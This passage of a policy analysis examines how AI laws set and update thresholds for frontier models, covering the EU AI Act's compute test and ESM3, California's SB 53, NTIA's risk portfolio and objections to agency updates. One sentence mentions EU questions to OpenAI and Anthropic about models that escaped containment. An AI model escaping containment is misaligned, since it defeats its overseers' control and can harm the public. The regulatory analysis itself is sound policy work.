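The model also has to be general-purpose, which probably excludes biological design tools. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues, 2026) examines how this affects the protein model ESM3. The Act's criteria for designation include biological sequences as an example of relevant inputs and outputs, which suggests that its drafters had biological risks in mind. But the Commission's guidelines treat a model as general-purpose if it took more than 10^23 operations to train and can generate text, speech,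 or images or video from text. ESM3 generates proteins, so it doesn't seem to qualify. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means, so the Commission could still try to designate ESM3.

Qureshi and colleagues assume that even the small, downloadable version of ESM3 meets the compute part of this test, at 1.07 × 10^24 operations. That figure fits the largest version. By the usual formula, the small version's 1.4 billion parameters and the 771 billion training tokens they cite give about 6.5 × 10^21 operations, well below the threshold. The downloadable version therefore probably meets neither part of the test.

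Studies for the Commission's research centre propose ways to make the criteria more measurable. One, in the *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, uses a statistical method, principal components analysis, to combine results from many benchmarks into a few underlying measures of ability. This should work well for finding strong general models, but a dangerous specialised model could still score low.

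*General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* proposes a way to measure how widely people use a model. Wide use matters for risks such as bias, where a small flaw affects many people. But developers of open-weight models often don't know how many users they have, and no one can count a model's users until it is released.

The Commission does not appear to have designated any model below the line. The rules on designation took effect in August 2025, but the scientific panel has existed only since June 2026, so it could not send alerts for the first ten months. The Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, published on 25 November 2026, mentions the first enforcement actions under the Act but no designation. The panel had contributed to questions for OpenAI and Anthropic about models that escaped containment, but those companies' leading models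 are probably above the line.

### Changing the line itself

The Commission can also change the 10^25 threshold and add benchmarks or indicators through a *delegated act*, which amends details of a law without a full legislative process. The Act mentions better algorithms and more efficient hardware as reasons to do so. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April 2026 that the Commission had not committed to an update, although experts and EU governments had urged one. The threshold was still 10^25 when the Commission's enforcement powers began in August.

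The growing number of covered models makes an update more urgent. *What Are Frontier AI Models?* (Sexton, 2026) reports that at least 30 models had passed the EU's threshold by June 2025. Maldonado cites Epoch AI's projection that roughly 30 notable models will exceed the higher American threshold by 2027, and more than 200 by 2030. These figures don't show whether a threshold should be raised or lowered, because many of the newly covered models may be harmless while dangerous ones remain below it. Arnold and Bernardo warn that a threshold can become too broad and too narrow at the same time. Moving the threshold can't correct both errors, so Bommasani and colleagues want laws to let officials replace the measure itself.

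California's SB 53 requires an annual reassessment, which Maldonado contrasts with the European Commission's power to amend its thresholds. Sexton adds that neither California nor New York has the EU's explicit power to designate models below the compute threshold. If a test found that a general-purpose model trained with 5 × 10^24 operations could help a novice make a weapon, the Commission could consider designating that model, while California would have to change its definition to cover it. SB 53 still goes further than SB 1047 would have. According to Arnold and Bernardo, SB 1047's final text allowed no updates to the definition except an inflation adjustment.

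### NTIA's risk portfolio

NTIA's approach to updating starts with a list of risks rather than with models, and gives each risk its own indicators, thresholds and responses. The list would include unlikely risks. The indicators can be social as well as technical, and could include how widely people have adopted a system or how easily they can get the physical materials for a weapon. The responses could include content moderation or controls on materials, as well as limits on model weights.

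Abuse imagery could therefore have its own entry, whatever the size of the models involved. But the choice of indicator would greatly affect when the government acted. Suppose it had planned to act once AI accounted for 1% of the reports that the Internet Watch Foundation confirmed. In 2025 the share was about 0.14%. AI reports had slightly more than doubled in a year. If they kept growing at that rate and the total stayed the same, the share would reach 1% around the middle of 2028. If the government had instead planned to act at 1,000 AI-generated videos a year, the 2025 count would already have been more than three times the threshold.

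Crossing a threshold would only prompt the government to consider a response. Officials could weigh the benefits and check for a false alarm, but they could also do nothing. A stricter version could require them to publish a decision, with reasons, by a deadline.

For open-weight models, NTIA particularly wanted *leading indicators*, signs that a risk is coming, such as the abilities of closed models. The abuse imagery example uses counts of past harm, so it would give no such warning.

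### Objections to updating

Arnold and Bernardo discuss three objections to letting an agency update a law's scope: companies can't plan for unpredictable changes, the agency may overreach, and it may lack the necessary expertise.

Carey (2025) argues in *Regulating Uncertainty* that the EU Act makes systemic risk a flexible but uncertain legal category. To address such unpredictability, Arnold and Bernardo propose regularly scheduled reviews with set procedures, advance notice and public comment.

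But a regular schedule can be too slow. With one review a year, a danger that appears at a random time waits six months on average for the next review. Open models are only about four months behind closed ones, so an open model with the same dangerous ability could often arrive before then. Arnold and Bernardo would also let the agency make quick updates between reviews, but companies can't plan for those. One compromise would be to let emergency additions lapse unless the next regular review confirms them.

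An agency would overreach if, for example, it used a law on extreme risks to regulate ordinary chatbots. Arnold and Bernardo suggest a *purpose clause*, which states in the law how far updates may go. Their sample wording limits updates to models that are the most advanced in at least one domain, or that "materially and substantially increase the risk of harm X". Unlike the EU's requirement that a model be general-purpose, this wording could cover a specialised biological model. It could also cover a small image generator if the law named abuse imagery as the harm.

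A purpose clause works only if someone can enforce it. The June letter to Anthropic went far beyond the rule it cited, and the restrictions ended before any court had ruled on them. Fast judicial review would make such a clause more useful.

The concern about expertise is serious for state agencies, which rarely employ people who can test advanced models. Arnold and Bernardo want the law to name a competent body to make the updates and to give it money, data and access to experts. Maldonado would give the job of defining frontier models to the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which already tests them.

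The EU's experience suggests that an agency needs more than legal powers. Since 2 August 2026 the EU's AI Office has been able to demand documents, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures. But Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, argues that the office still depends heavily on companies' own criteria. Companies decide what "safe" means, which results are conclusive and when to stop testing, and the law doesn't require them to disclose these as choices. Martino Lena proposes a public taxonomy that would make the choices visible. In a two-stage system, these choices can determine whether a limit applies, since a developer that stops testing too early may never find the ability that would trigger it.

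Updates can also remove models from a law's scope. Arnold and Bernardo suggest exempting a model that has fallen out of use or has not materially contributed to a given risk after months of deployment. They would also let legislators exempt open models in general and restrict them later only if it is shown that they materially increase marginal risk, that lighter measures don't suffice, and that the restriction is narrow. This high standard of proof protects useful releases. But if officials can meet it only with evidence from models that people have already downloaded, the restriction will come too late for those models, so the law would have to let officials use tests of closed models with the same ability.
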